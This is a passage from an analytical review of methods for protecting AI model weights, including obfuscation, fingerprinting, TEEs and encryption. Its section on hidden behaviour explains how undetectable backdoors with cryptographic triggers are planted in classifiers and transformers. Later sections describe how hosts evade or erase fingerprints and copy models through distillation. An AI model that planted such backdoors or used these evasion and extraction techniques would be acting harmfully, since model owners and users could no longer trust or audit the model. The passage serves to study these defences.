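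*Towards Verifiable AI* describes a much faster method, which records the model's internal numbers and reveals a sample of them. Committing to the record took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4 milliseconds. But the method relies on measured differences between models instead of a hard mathematical problem, and it shows the user some of those internal numbers.

None of these proofs protects the weights from the host, because the machine that makes the proof has to calculate with them. The proofs suit an owner who runs the model on its own servers or puts the prover inside a TEE. A host that broke the TEE could steal the weights and forge attestations, but it still could not prove a false answer.

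A proof also doesn't show whether the committed model is good. Anyone can calculate Sable's commitment from a published model file. If the model is secret, users learn only that different answers came from the same weights, unless an auditor has examined those weights and confirmed the commitment.

### Hidden behaviour in readable weights

Even when a model's weights are public, outsiders may not be able to find every hidden behaviour by studying them. Cheng and colleagues describe their fingerprinting method as planting a backdoor, a response that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Their backdoors are harmless, but the method depends on people inspecting the weights being unable to find them all. Those people therefore have no assurance that the owner didn't also plant harmful ones.

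Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that this problem can be unsolvable. They gave two ways to plant such backdoors in classifiers, which sort inputs into categories.

The first works for any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. The attacker adds a check that looks for a valid signature hidden in tiny details of the input, such as the last digits of a picture's colour values. If it finds one, the attacker chooses the model's answer. Someone who can only query the model cannot find an input on which the altered and original models differ, because that would require forging a signature.

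Someone who could read the model would see the signature check. The result is therefore a particular problem for owners who hide their weights, because obfuscation, TEEs and encryption all prevent outsiders from finding the check this way. Testing a hidden model, however thoroughly, cannot rule out this kind of backdoor.

The second construction stays hidden even when the inspector has all the weights and the training data. It applies to two simple kinds of model that start with a layer of random numbers and train only what comes after. The attacker draws those numbers so that they contain a secret direction, and can change the model's answer by shifting an input slightly along it. The numbers look random to anyone who does not know the direction. The proof for one kind of model assumes that a variant of learning with errors is hard, and the proof for the other assumes that it is hard to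 find a faint, sparse pattern in noisy data.

This second backdoor could also get past a report on how the owner trained the model. The owner can use the approved program and data, and tamper only with the random numbers. The report would have to show that the numbers came from a source the owner could not influence.

The proof does not cover large language models trained in the usual way. OML 1.0's fingerprints come from ordinary fine-tuning, and there is no proof that they are undetectable. Kalavasis and colleagues later extended the result to general neural networks in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), but their construction needs indistinguishability obfuscation, which is not yet practical. In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns and colleagues built backdoors with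 cryptographic triggers into transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A tester who has the weights but not the secret cannot activate these backdoors.

Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024) showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that users can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Suppose the right answer is always a fixed multiple of the input, and a user suspects that the input 5 is a trigger. The user can pick a random number, say 38, ask the model about 43 and 38, and subtract the second answer from the first. This gives the answer for 5 without showing the model a 5. The method depends on the right answers following a simple mathematical rule, and nobody knows of such a rule for open-ended questions in ordinary language.

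### What each family lets outsiders check

| Method | Read the weights | Know the architecture | Confirm which model is running | Rule out hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | No, unless someone breaks the disguise | Partly | Only on the user's own machine, by comparing files | No |
| Fingerprinting | Yes, with the fingerprints included | Yes | Only on the user's own machine, if all copies are identical | No, though researchers can search the weights |
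| TEEs | No | If the owner allows it | Yes, while the hardware is secure | No, though a trusted inspector can examine the model first |
| FHE with encrypted weights | No | Yes | Not without a separate proof | No |
| Functional encryption | No | No, in the strongest version | Not without a separate proof | No |

Cheng and colleagues answer a plain "no" for TEEs. That is correct about reading the weights, but a TEE is the only one of these methods that, by itself, lets a distant user check which model is answering. If the owner also lets an independent inspector study the weights, attestation can show that every later answer comes from the model that was inspected. Any researcher can study a fingerprinted model without asking the owner, but a user of somebody else's server still has to trust the host about which model it runs.

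## Can the model run without the owner's permission?

Where a model runs and whose permission it needs to run are separate questions. Cheng and colleagues call a model local if users can hold it on their own premises and deploy it "without relying on a central entity". A protection method can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. For example, a hospital can have a model on its own servers and still be unable to use it when the owner's computers are down.

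Two of OML's goals conflict. Cheng and colleagues want a downloaded model to be independent of its creator, but they also want the creator to approve every use.

### One question under each method

Suppose a doctor asks the hospital's diagnostic model about one scan. The hospital already has the protected model file and runs the heavy computation on its own machines.

If the owner has obfuscated the model, the program needs a permission token made for that scan. The hospital sends the owner a coded form of the scan, waits for the token and then runs the model without further contact. With a scheme such as KeyObf, which gives each customer one key, the hospital doesn't need to contact the owner again after the key arrives.

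A fingerprinted model can run without a signed permission token, but the OML 1.0 agreement requires the host to send every question to the platform and wait for a token before answering. If the platform fails, a hospital hosting the model has to either leave a doctor's question unanswered or break the agreement and risk its deposit.

A TEE must connect to the owner's key server and an attestation service when it starts. After that, the hospital can run the model offline, unless the owner requires a token for each question. A restart clears the key from memory, so the loader has to request it again.

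The owner of a model in a TEE can also make permission expire. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that rents out anonymous hosts' computers. Each machine must prove about every 72 minutes that it is still running approved software in a TEE. Its attestation request passes through the network's own key server to Intel's attestation service, and a machine that fails gets no more work. If a host's internet address changes, its encrypted virtual machine becomes permanently inaccessible and the host has to request a new one. These controls work only if nobody can forge an attestation, which the physical attacks described earlier make doubtful.

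With FHE, the hospital's machines run the model but produce an encrypted diagnosis that only the owner can decrypt. In one version of the design, Cheng and colleagues also keep the encryption key private, so the hospital has to contact the owner twice, once to encrypt the scan and once to decrypt the diagnosis.

| Method | Needed at the start | Needed for each question | If the owner disappears |
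|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation with tokens | Nobody | Token issuer | Only questions that already have tokens work |
| Obfuscation with one key per customer | Key issuer | Nobody | The model keeps working |
| Fingerprinting (OML 1.0) | Nobody | Platform, but only under the contract | The model keeps working |
| TEE without tokens | Key server and attestation service | Nobody | The model works until the machine restarts |
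| TEE with tokens | Key server and attestation service | Token issuer | Only questions that already have tokens work, until a restart |
| FHE with encrypted weights | Nobody | Owner, to decrypt the answer | The hospital gets no readable answers |
| Functional encryption | Nobody | Owner, to encrypt the question | Only questions the owner has already encrypted work |

### Is encrypted inference local?

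Cheng and colleagues mark cryptography as local and TEEs as only sometimes local. By their own definition, FHE should score worse than a TEE, because a TEE can answer thousands of questions after one contact with the owner, while FHE needs the owner for every answer. The hospital can't use the encrypted file on its disk without the owner's key, so it depends on the owner as much as it would with a closed service, and the arithmetic is thousands of times slower.

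The owner could reduce this dependence by putting the decryption key in a TEE at the hospital, so that the hospital could read its answers without a connection. But the key also decrypts the weights, so anyone who broke into the TEE could steal the model. The owner would again be relying on trusted hardware, which FHE was meant to make unnecessary. Some schemes divide the key among several parties, but the hospital would then have to contact more parties to read its answers.

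With functional encryption, the hospital needs the owner to encrypt each scan but not to decrypt the result. The hospital's file turns the encrypted scan directly into a readable diagnosis. Suppose the hospital has 500 scans to process overnight and loses its connection to the owner at midnight. If the owner encrypted all the scans in the evening, the hospital can still finish the work and read the results. With FHE, it could not read the 500 encrypted diagnoses until the connection returned.

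This works only for questions the hospital knows in advance. A doctor who wants to ask a follow-up question needs the owner again. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The owner would therefore have to encrypt the growing text again at every step, unless the encrypted function generated the whole answer. Either way, functional encryption for large models is far from practical.

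### Why the owner has to limit the number of answers

An owner could give a customer, such as a hospital, permanent permission to send the model any query, so that the customer no longer depends on the owner. But the customer could then collect unlimited answers and use them to train a copy of the model without breaking its protection.

Cheng and colleagues prove that no scheme can prevent an attacker from running a model without the owner's permission if the attacker has unlimited computing power and can query the model without limit. The proof is very simple for a small model. If a model takes ten yes-or-no symptoms as input, there are only 1,024 possible inputs, so a customer can submit them all, record the answers and use that record instead of the model.

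Nobody could ask a language model every possible question, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different 100-token questions. For such models, the proof uses a result from learning theory. The attacker asks a random sample of questions, then searches a family of candidate models for the one that best fits the answers. If the family includes the original model, the copy's average error approaches zero as the sample grows.

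A companion theorem gives a number of answers that is enough for a copy of a chosen quality:

> *N* ≥ *C* × (*d* + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

Here *N* is the number of answers, and ε is the average squared error the attacker will tolerate, for a model whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. The attempt fails with probability at most δ. The pseudo-dimension *d* measures how complex the family of candidate models is. Cheng and colleagues do not give a value for the constant *C*, so the example below sets it to 1.

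Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk by multiplying 1,000 measurements by secret weights and adding the results. The measurements and the risk all lie between 0 and 1. For this family of models, *d* is 1,000. An attacker who wants a typical error of about 0.1 sets ε to 0.01, and one who wants to succeed 99% of the time sets δ to 0.01:

> (1,000 + 4.6) / 0.01² ≈ 10 million answers

Doubling ε to 0.02 cuts the number of answers needed to about 2.5 million. A model twice as complex would need about twice as many. Reducing the chance of failure from one in a hundred to one in a million adds less than 1% to the total.

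An owner who wants to prevent copying must therefore sell fewer than 10 million answers. But selling fewer does not make the model safe, because the theorem gives a number that is enough for copying, which may not be the smallest such number. In this example, an attacker can set one measurement to 1 and the others to 0, so that the answer is the weight for that measurement. Repeating this for each measurement reveals the whole model exactly in 1,000 questions.

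The paper's own appendix supports this. Its formula for models that give only yes-or-no answers grows more slowly as the tolerated error shrinks. With *d* still at 1,000 and a copy that may be wrong 1% of the time, the formula gives about 461,000 answers.

Real attackers can also start from a public model that already has most of the abilities they want, and they may need to copy only one skill. The theorem leaves out these advantages, but it also assumes that the attacker can find the best-fitting candidate, which may take an impossible amount of computing for a large model. The formula is therefore a poor guide to how many answers an owner can safely sell.

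### The claimed minimum cost of theft

Cheng and colleagues nevertheless rely on this kind of reasoning for Melange, their mixed design, in which a TEE or encryption seals some layers and obfuscation protects the rest. They calculate the cost of stealing the sealed layers as

> price per answer × number of answers + cost of training the copy

Cheng and colleagues say learning theory guarantees that an attacker needs a minimum number of answers to steal the model. The owner sets the price of each answer, so they conclude that the owner controls the lowest possible cost of theft "no matter how clever and how powerful the attacker is".

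The theorem does not support this conclusion. If the owner of the risk model charged one cent per answer, an attacker who tests one measurement at a time would pay $10 to steal it, not the minimum of $100,000 the owner would calculate by assuming that theft takes at least 10 million answers.

Learning theory has proven minimums for how many answers an attacker needs to copy a model, but they usually apply to the hardest model in a family and to an attacker who receives random examples. A particular model may be easier to copy, and an attacker who chooses the questions may need fewer answers.

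The mixed design also gives a thief more information than the final answers. A thief who has undone the obfuscation can read the numbers going into and out of the sealed layers, because the obfuscated layers run as ordinary software. If the sealed part is a single multiplication with 4,096 inputs, five varied texts of 1,000 tokens should be enough to solve for its weights, by the method described earlier for the genomic model. Sealing several layers together, with functions such as ReLU between them, would make this much harder, but nobody has proved how many answers a thief would then need.

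### Copying through answers in practice

Distillation is training one model on another's answers. Developers commonly use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but most owners forbid competitors from distilling their models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using distillation to copy abilities from Claude. It attributes more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. The exchanges went through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each. Honest customers would reach a per-account limit low enough to stop such a campaign before the attackers did.

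The numbers have since grown. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, coming from over 3,500 accounts and peaking at almost three million a day. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, reports nearly 200 million exchanges in total across five campaigns.

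Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on selling them advanced chips, so it has an interest in the outcome. But American security agencies have made similar accusations. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) names six Chinese companies and lists Claude and versions of GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets. The agencies conclude that distillation has let these companies develop their models considerably faster and more cheaply.

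These figures measure how much the companies queried Claude but not how closely their models matched it. Anthropic describes campaigns aimed at particular abilities, such as coding and using software tools. A model that gains those abilities can compete with Claude without meeting the OML definition of extraction, which requires the copy to give nearly the same answer as the original to every question.

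This may explain why the campaigns were so much smaller than the theorem suggests. If *d* were the number of weights in an eight-billion-weight model, the formula above would give about 80 trillion answers. The largest campaign collected about half a million times fewer. The comparison is loose, because the formula counts single answers and one exchange can contain hundreds of tokens, but it shows that an owner can take little comfort from a large theoretical number.

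All these campaigns targeted models on servers where the owner could see the traffic. Anthropic traced them through internet addresses, request records and payment methods that several accounts shared. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An owner whose model runs on a disconnected machine would have none of these records.

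A TEE could limit how many questions the model answers without a connection. Cheng and colleagues note that the program inside it can count questions, so the owner could issue an allowance each time the machine starts. Choosing the allowance is difficult because a count alone cannot distinguish a busy customer from a thief. A hospital that asks 2,000 questions a day asks 730,000 a year, almost five times as many as the campaign that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek.

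### Gemini on customers' premises

Google already lets customers run Gemini, its leading closed model, in their own data centres. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) announced this for Google Distributed Cloud, a version of Google's cloud software that runs on the customer's premises. The air-gapped version, which has no outside connection, became generally available in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025).

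According to *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026), the air-gapped version runs on hardware that Google supplies. The connected version can run on the customer's own hardware, but Google manages the software.

In April 2026, the cloud company Cirrascale began offering Gemini on hardware that Google does not own. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes a Dell machine with eight NVIDIA GPUs. Either Cirrascale or the customer can own the machine, and it can run in the customer's building with no connection to the internet or to Google. Cirrascale launched the service as a preview and expected to make it generally available in June or July.

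Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat that the system is "completely outside of Google". This is true of the hardware, but according to Cirrascale's own announcement, customers still get Gemini through Google Distributed Cloud. Buying the machine does not include buying the model, so if the contract ended, the customer would keep the eight GPUs but could no longer run Gemini on them.

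While the machine is running, it can answer questions without anyone's consent. Other events still require an outside company:

| Event | Who the customer needs |
|---|---|
| Asking a question | Nobody |
| Getting a new version of Gemini | Google, through a private connection, or Cirrascale, to replace the server |
| Restoring a machine that has detected tampering | Cirrascale, Dell or Google |
| Fixing a security flaw in the chips | The chips' makers |

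The model is only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Driggers presented this as protection against theft, but it also means that the machine must reload the weights, and any key needed to decrypt them, after a power cut. Driggers did not explain how a machine that may never connect to Google would do this. If reloading requires a visit from Cirrascale or a new key from Google, the customer can run the model independently only until the next power cut.

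The machine also locks itself if someone violates its confidential computing rules, and the customer must then return it. VentureBeat concludes that even someone who has the hardware cannot access the model. The cheap attacks on processor memory described earlier are a reason to doubt this, unless the tamper detection also covers devices attached to the memory bus.

NVIDIA's role is less visible to the customer. Google relies on the GPU's confidential mode to keep the weights secret, and NVIDIA presents this technology as the foundation for running leading closed models on customers' premises. Unlike a connected machine, an air-gapped one can't receive news of revoked NVIDIA certificates or fixed flaws until someone brings it an update. Disconnecting the machine therefore makes the customer more independent but leaves the owner with older security information.

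Google's partners also sell Gemini at flat prices, which do little to limit copying through its answers. VentureBeat lists an "all-you-can-eat" price per machine among the options, and Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* advertises a single licence for each server. Each extra answer then costs the customer almost nothing, so the minimum cost of theft that Cheng and colleagues calculate from the price per answer no longer applies.

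A machine that handles 32 questions at a time and takes 20 seconds to answer each would produce about 138,000 answers a day. At that rate, it would match the volume of the campaign attributed to DeepSeek in just over a day and the one attributed to MiniMax in about three months. Google could forbid this in the contract, but it would have no traffic to examine if the machine were air-gapped. It would have to rely on records inside the machine, on Cirrascale, or on recognising a copy after its release.

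Google also plans a version of Gemini for customers who fear that Google or the American government might cut them off. 葉 (2026), in *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年*, reports that Google intends to offer it on Google Cloud Dedicated, a service that local companies operate in Europe and elsewhere. The local operator can keep the system running for up to 12 months without a connection to Google and can block Google's updates. Google has not announced when Gemini will be available there.

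## Can users change the model without ending the protection?

On mutability, the user's freedom to change a model, Cheng and colleagues answer "yes" for fingerprinting, TEEs and cryptography, and "no" for obfuscation. The property matters because many users want to adapt a model. The hospital in the earlier examples might train a diagnostic model on images from its own scanners, or shrink it to fit a cheaper machine. Besides fine-tuning and distillation, users commonly make three kinds of change:

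- **Add-on weights**, which developers call LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leave the original weights alone and train a small correction to them. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a correction made from two columns and two rows has 4,000 numbers, while the layer has a million.
- **Compression**, or quantisation, stores each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks an eight-billion-weight model from 16 gigabytes to 4.
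- **Merging** combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them.

Anyone who holds a fingerprinted model can make all five changes. The same freedom lets a host erase the fingerprints, sometimes without meaning to.

### Fingerprints after ordinary fine-tuning

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned their fingerprinted models on Alpaca, a public set of about 50,000 instructions with answers. After three passes through the data, they counted the secret pairs that still worked:

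| Pairs planted | Pairs still working | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63 | 98% |
| 256 | 254 | 99% |
| 1,024 | 712 | 70% |
| 2,048 | 962 | 47% |
| 4,096 | 1,049 | 26% |
| 8,192 | 1,171 | 14% |

This training was not aimed at the fingerprints, and the models stayed within 5% of the original's accuracy.

Suppose half the pairs survive and a host hides 5% of its uses. Each probe then has a 2.5% chance of catching the host instead of 5%. By the detection formula given earlier, 100 probes miss the host about 8% of the time, up from 0.6% when all the pairs survive. The owner would need about 200 probes to get back to 0.6%. If only 14% of the pairs survive, 100 probes miss the host almost half the time.

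Planting more pairs still helps an owner who can send many probes, because more pairs survive in total. But the owner does not know which pairs a particular host has erased. The owner could fine-tune its own copy and keep the pairs that survive, although a host with different data might erase different ones.

### Hosts that try to avoid detection

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tests ten fingerprinting schemes against a host that wants to keep using the model without getting caught. Its authors had little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses, since four of the five had also worked on OML and one of the ten schemes was the earlier method that plants slightly unlikely answers.

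The host in these tests has the weights and knows how the scheme works, but does not know the secret pairs and has no other model of equal quality. The tests used versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 with about one billion and eight billion weights.

Most of the schemes train the model to give an exact answer, which the host can prevent by steering the model away from its first choice of words. The model assigns unusually high probability to answers it has memorised, so the host can watch for this and leave other answers alone, which keeps the service useful. Some schemes use questions that look like random characters, which the host can refuse to answer.

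According to the paper's summary table, eight schemes failed on every secret question, one on 94% and one on 65%. The attacks usually lowered the model's score on four standard tests by less than 10%. Some of these figures are for an owner who accepts only an exact answer. When the owner accepted the secret word anywhere in the reply, the host evaded 95% of the questions from Chain & Hash and about 90% of those from another scheme, FPEdit. The abstract's claim that the attacks bypass all ten schemes "completely" is therefore too strong.

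The success rate is also measured per question rather than per host. If 95% of 128 questions fail, about six still work. Chain & Hash uses random words as answers, so six matches would be strong evidence against a service that always runs the copied model. A licensed host that hides only 5% of its uses is much less likely to be caught. Each probe would have a 0.25% chance (5% of 5%) of catching it, and 100 probes would miss it 78% of the time.

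Nasery and colleagues point out that training fingerprints less strongly makes them harder to spot, because the model produces them with less confidence, but also makes them easier to erase through ordinary fine-tuning.

The scheme that held up best trains the model to favour a secret set of words, rather than give fixed answers, when it answers questions on one subject, such as health. The owner checks for the mark by counting those words. After the attack, 35% of answers still showed the mark clearly, compared with about 1% for an unmarked model. Ten questions would produce three or four matches on average, so the owner would probably still recognise the copy. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) presents a later version of this scheme and reports that the mark survived every change tested on three models, including fine-tuning that often erased older fingerprints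 entirely.

### Secret questions that look ordinary

*SIF* (Zhao, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack on fingerprinted models that answer questions about pictures. The host runs a second, much smaller model for comparison. If a question looks unnatural, or the two models' answers have almost no words in common, the host sends the small model's answer, which contains no fingerprint. This added about 14% to the computation and affected fewer than 5% of normal questions. Under this attack, three older fingerprinting schemes worked on at most 11% of their secret questions.

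Their defence, SIF, leaves the model unchanged and hides the secret in the question. The owner makes tiny changes to an ordinary photograph, so that the model still gives a sensible description but uses more words from a secret list. Zhao and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with about seven billion weights:

| Change or attack | LLaVA-1.5: questions still working | Qwen2.5-VL: questions still working |
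|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a second model | 86% | 85% |
| Compression to 8 bits | 89% | 98% |
| Compression to 4 bits | 49% | 88% |
| Fine-tuning, six versions of each model | 31–67% | 43–89% |

However, it is simpler for a host to alter the pictures. Saving them again as JPEG files cut LLaVA's share to 18%, and resizing them cut it to 23%. That 18% is still 36 matches on the 200 test questions. Unrelated models produced none, but Zhao and colleagues had set the threshold for each question to prevent those models from matching.

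*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting* applies a similar idea to text. The owner searches for a short piece of text that, when placed before a multiple-choice question, switches the model's answer to a particular wrong one. If the text switches the answer from B to D, for example, the owner asks a suspect model the altered question and checks whether it answers D. A model descended from the owner's should make the same switch more often than an unrelated one.

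The tests covered four source models, each with 9 to 16 descendants and 8 to 11 unrelated models for comparison. The owner asked 20 questions. On average, a model from the owner's family scored higher than an unrelated one 98.6% of the time. But the owner needs a fixed threshold to make an accusation, and for Llama 3 the gap between the two groups was small. Its descendants gave the target answer to about nine of the 20 questions on average, and unrelated models to about six.

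The fingerprint also passed to a model trained only on the original model's answers. After training on 2,472 of Mistral-7B's answers, a Llama 2 model outscored 88% of the unrelated models, up from 31%. At least one unrelated model scored as high, so a threshold low enough to catch this copy would also have flagged an innocent developer's model. The training questions were multiple-choice too, which may have helped the fingerprint transfer.

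The researchers also tested a host that learned half of the secret questions and trained a small add-on to erase them. The leaked questions stopped working, but many of the others still worked, including at least 80% of them when the owner had spread the added text over eight places in the question. Spreading the text also makes it look less strange, which matters because Nasery and colleagues blocked every question from three older schemes that used the same search method.

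### Merging several marked copies

A host with two copies of a model can average their weights. If fingerprinting raised a weight from 2.0 to 2.4 in one copy and left it at 2.0 in the other, averaging gives 2.2 and removes half the change.

Cheng and colleagues merged four copies, each with its own 256 pairs. All 1,024 pairs still worked when the secret questions were natural text. When the questions were random tokens, 72% or 93% worked, depending on the merging method. The experiment tested whether several parties could plant fingerprints separately, but it also suggests that a cheating host who merged the copies would end up with a model carrying the marks of all four. The fingerprints in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting* also survived merging at every mixing ratio tested, although that test combined two closely related Qwen models.

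Hosts do better if they run their copies side by side and answer only when the copies agree. Cheng and colleagues propose a way to identify these copies. Suppose two hosts cooperate. The owner divides all the copies into groups A, B and C and plants three pairs, each in every group but one. If the hosts' copies come from A and B, both contain the pair that the owner left out of C. The copies therefore agree on that pair's answer, so the owner can rule out every copy in C. The owner then repeats this with different groups.

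For 1,000 copies, about 60 questions would identify the two hosts if the owner could plant new pairs along the way. But the owner must plant all the pairs before release, which takes more of them. The number needed grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of cooperating copies. If the hosts answer arbitrarily whenever their copies disagree, no scheme is guaranteed to identify them. Cheng and colleagues' method would probably identify at least one, but they acknowledge it needs far too many pairs to be practical.

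### Could a mark be impossible to remove?

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), an early paper on fingerprinting image classifiers, observes that a thief could remove a mark by setting every weight to zero. This would also destroy the model, so removal matters only if the model still works well afterwards.

Even by that standard, no mark can resist everyone. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) notes that a host with enough knowledge to train its own unmarked model can always remove the mark. Such a host has less reason to steal a model, so the paper focuses on hosts with less knowledge.

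In its scheme, the owner adds a small secret number to the score that the model gives each word in its vocabulary. To check a suspect, the owner multiplies each secret number by the change in that word's score and adds up the results. Suppose the secret numbers are +1, −1 and +1. An untouched copy gives

> (1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) + (1 × 1) = 3

A host that does not know the secret numbers might add 2 to the first two scores. The changes are then +3, +1 and +1, and the total is

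> (1 × 3) + (−1 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 3

The host's two changes cancel out. Other changes could lower the total, but the paper proves that, under its assumptions about what the host knows, any high-quality model made by altering the marked one keeps a high total.

Experiments are less encouraging. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that ordinary fine-tuning removed a word-frequency mark from Llama 2 7B. *OpenStamp* (2026) compared four ways of building such marks into the same model, and further training on web text weakened all four. One of them, called Unremovable, held up best after training on instructions, and compression hardly affected it, but fine-tuning still made it harder to detect. New training data may give a host some of the outside knowledge that the proof assumes it lacks. Owners can make removal harder, but they cannot count on a mark surviving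 repeated training.

### Changing a model inside a TEE

Cheng and colleagues note that the program in a TEE can offer fine-tuning as well as inference. A hospital, for example, would send its training data to the program, which would train the model in protected memory and keep the result there. Protection slowed training only moderately in tests by Asad and Grunseid, so speed is not the main obstacle.

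The hospital can make only the changes that the program permits. It can compress the model or merge it with another only if the program includes that function. The hospital cannot add a missing function, because the altered program would fail the owner's attestation check.

Owners also have a security reason to limit the changes users can make, because those changes can reveal secret weights. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input first by 3 and then by 5, and both weights are secret. A user who enters 1 gets 15 and cannot tell which two numbers produced it. If the program lets the user add 1 to the first weight, the answer becomes (3 + 1) × 5 = 20. The difference between the two answers is the second weight, 5, and dividing 15 by 5 gives the first.

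Real models are much more complicated, but a thief who could choose the add-on weights freely would gain the same kind of extra information. An owner can reduce this risk by accepting only training examples and keeping the finished add-on inside the TEE. The hospital then cannot inspect the add-on it paid to train, or take it to another supplier.

### Training under encryption

With FHE, a host can change weights it cannot read. In the toy scheme described earlier, the pair (12, 285) hides the number 2. Adding 300 to the second number gives (12, 585), which decrypts to 5. In this narrow sense, Cheng and colleagues are right to call an encrypted model mutable.

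But a host that changes weights blindly will probably ruin the model. It could run the training on encrypted numbers, but it would need the owner to decrypt the results to find out whether the training was working. Functional encryption is stricter because the host's file works for only one function, so a changed model would need a new file from the owner.

Training under FHE is also extremely slow. In *FELID*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained add-on weights for a BERT-style language model with only two layers. One batch of 16 examples took 650 seconds on an H200 GPU, compared with 5,238 seconds for the previous best method on the same hardware. A full run needs many batches, although the abstract describes this one as completing the fine-tuning. At that speed, a run with 2,500 examples and the five passes that Zhang and colleagues used would take about six days.

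Encrypted training lowered the model's quality slightly. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of the model on three language tasks. The average score was 0.746 for one version and 0.736 for the other, compared with 0.750 and 0.755 after the same training without encryption.

FELID would not help an owner who distrusts the host, because the server holds the original weights unencrypted. The customer has the key, so the encryption hides the customer's training data and the resulting add-on from the server. Encrypting the original weights as well would make training even slower.

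### Can an obfuscated model take add-on weights?

Cheng and colleagues' "no" for obfuscation is too strict for add-on weights. If *W* is a layer's secret weight matrix and *A* and *B* are the two small matrices of the add-on, then

> *X*(*W* + *AB*) = *XW* + *XAB*

The obfuscated program already calculates *XW*. The host can calculate *XAB* separately and add it without reading *W*, if it can find the layer's input *X* and change the layer's output. An owner could make this easy by including a place for add-ons in the program.

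The same approach could work with partitioned inference, in which a TEE corrects the results of disguised weights. An add-on has the same form as the low-rank masks described earlier, so the TEE could apply it with just as little computation. In a scheme such as Amulet, which also disguises the data between layers, the TEE or the owner would have to disguise the add-on to match.

Training the add-on is harder because ordinary training works backwards from the model's errors, which requires the weights of the later layers. A host without those weights could try random adjustments and keep the ones that help, but this is slow. It could also train the add-on on a similar public model and hope that it works with the secret one.

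Other changes are less practical. If a host averaged disguised weights with those of an ordinary model, it would mix unrelated columns. Fine-tuning is possible if the program allows changes to its weights, but then fine-tuning can also repair some of the deliberate damage, as in the NNSplitter test described earlier.

### Who decides which changes to allow

| Change | Fingerprinting | Obfuscation | TEE | FHE with encrypted weights |
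|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Host decides | Difficult without the real weights | Owner decides, through the program | Possible in principle, but the owner must decrypt the results |
| Add-on weights | Host decides | Possible if the host can reach the layers' inputs and outputs | Owner decides, through the program | Possible in principle, but the owner must decrypt the results |
| Compression | Host decides | Usually needs the owner | Owner decides, through the program | Needs the owner |
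| Merging | Host decides | Usually needs the owner | Owner decides, through the program | Possible in principle with a model of the same design |

Distillation is missing from the table because it needs only answers, so any host that can collect enough of them can attempt it.

For TEEs, a "yes" for mutability means that users can change the model only if the owner allows it. Some closed services already let customers fine-tune models on similar terms. Cheng and colleagues criticise those services because the provider's interface limits what customers can do, and the same criticism applies to a model in a TEE.

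Only fingerprinting lets the host decide how to change the model, so the owner cannot prevent changes it objects to, such as training that removes the model's safeguards. As a compromise, a program in a TEE could let users fine-tune the model freely, run a safety test after each change, and stop answering if the score fell too low. Users could inspect the test in advance and use attestation to confirm that the program applied it, but the owner would still choose the test and the passing score.

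## Who controls the user's data?

A model's owner may want full control over the model, and its user may want full control over the data, but a protection method can provide one without the other. A hospital that runs an ordinary open-weight model on its own servers has full control of its patients' data, while the model's owner has no control over the model. If the owner instead encrypts the weights and decrypts each diagnosis, the owner controls every use of the model but can also read every diagnosis.

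### Why the published tables disagree

Cheng and colleagues rate the four families on privacy twice in the same appendix, with different results:

| Method | Is user data private? | Do users have full control of their data? |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | Yes | Yes |
| Fingerprinting | No | Yes, unless the owner bills for use |
| TEEs | Yes | No |
| Cryptography | No, unless combined with a TEE | No |

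A third table lists "perfect protection of user data privacy" among the advantages of TEEs. Cheng and colleagues do not explain the difference, but both answers for TEEs make sense if they address different questions. The "yes" is justified because a working TEE prevents the machine's operator from reading the user's data. But the user does not fully control that data, because the program loaded into the TEE determines what happens to it, and the owner may have written that program. The program could keep a copy of each query or send it to the owner over an encrypted connection. The user also has to trust the chip's maker.

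A hospital that hosts the model itself can limit this risk by blocking all outgoing traffic except requests for permission tokens. It should do the same with an obfuscated model, despite the two "yes" ratings. The hospital cannot easily read an obfuscated program, so the program could hide patient data in its token requests. The hospital can prevent this by using its own simple software to prepare and send the requests.

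### What the owner learns

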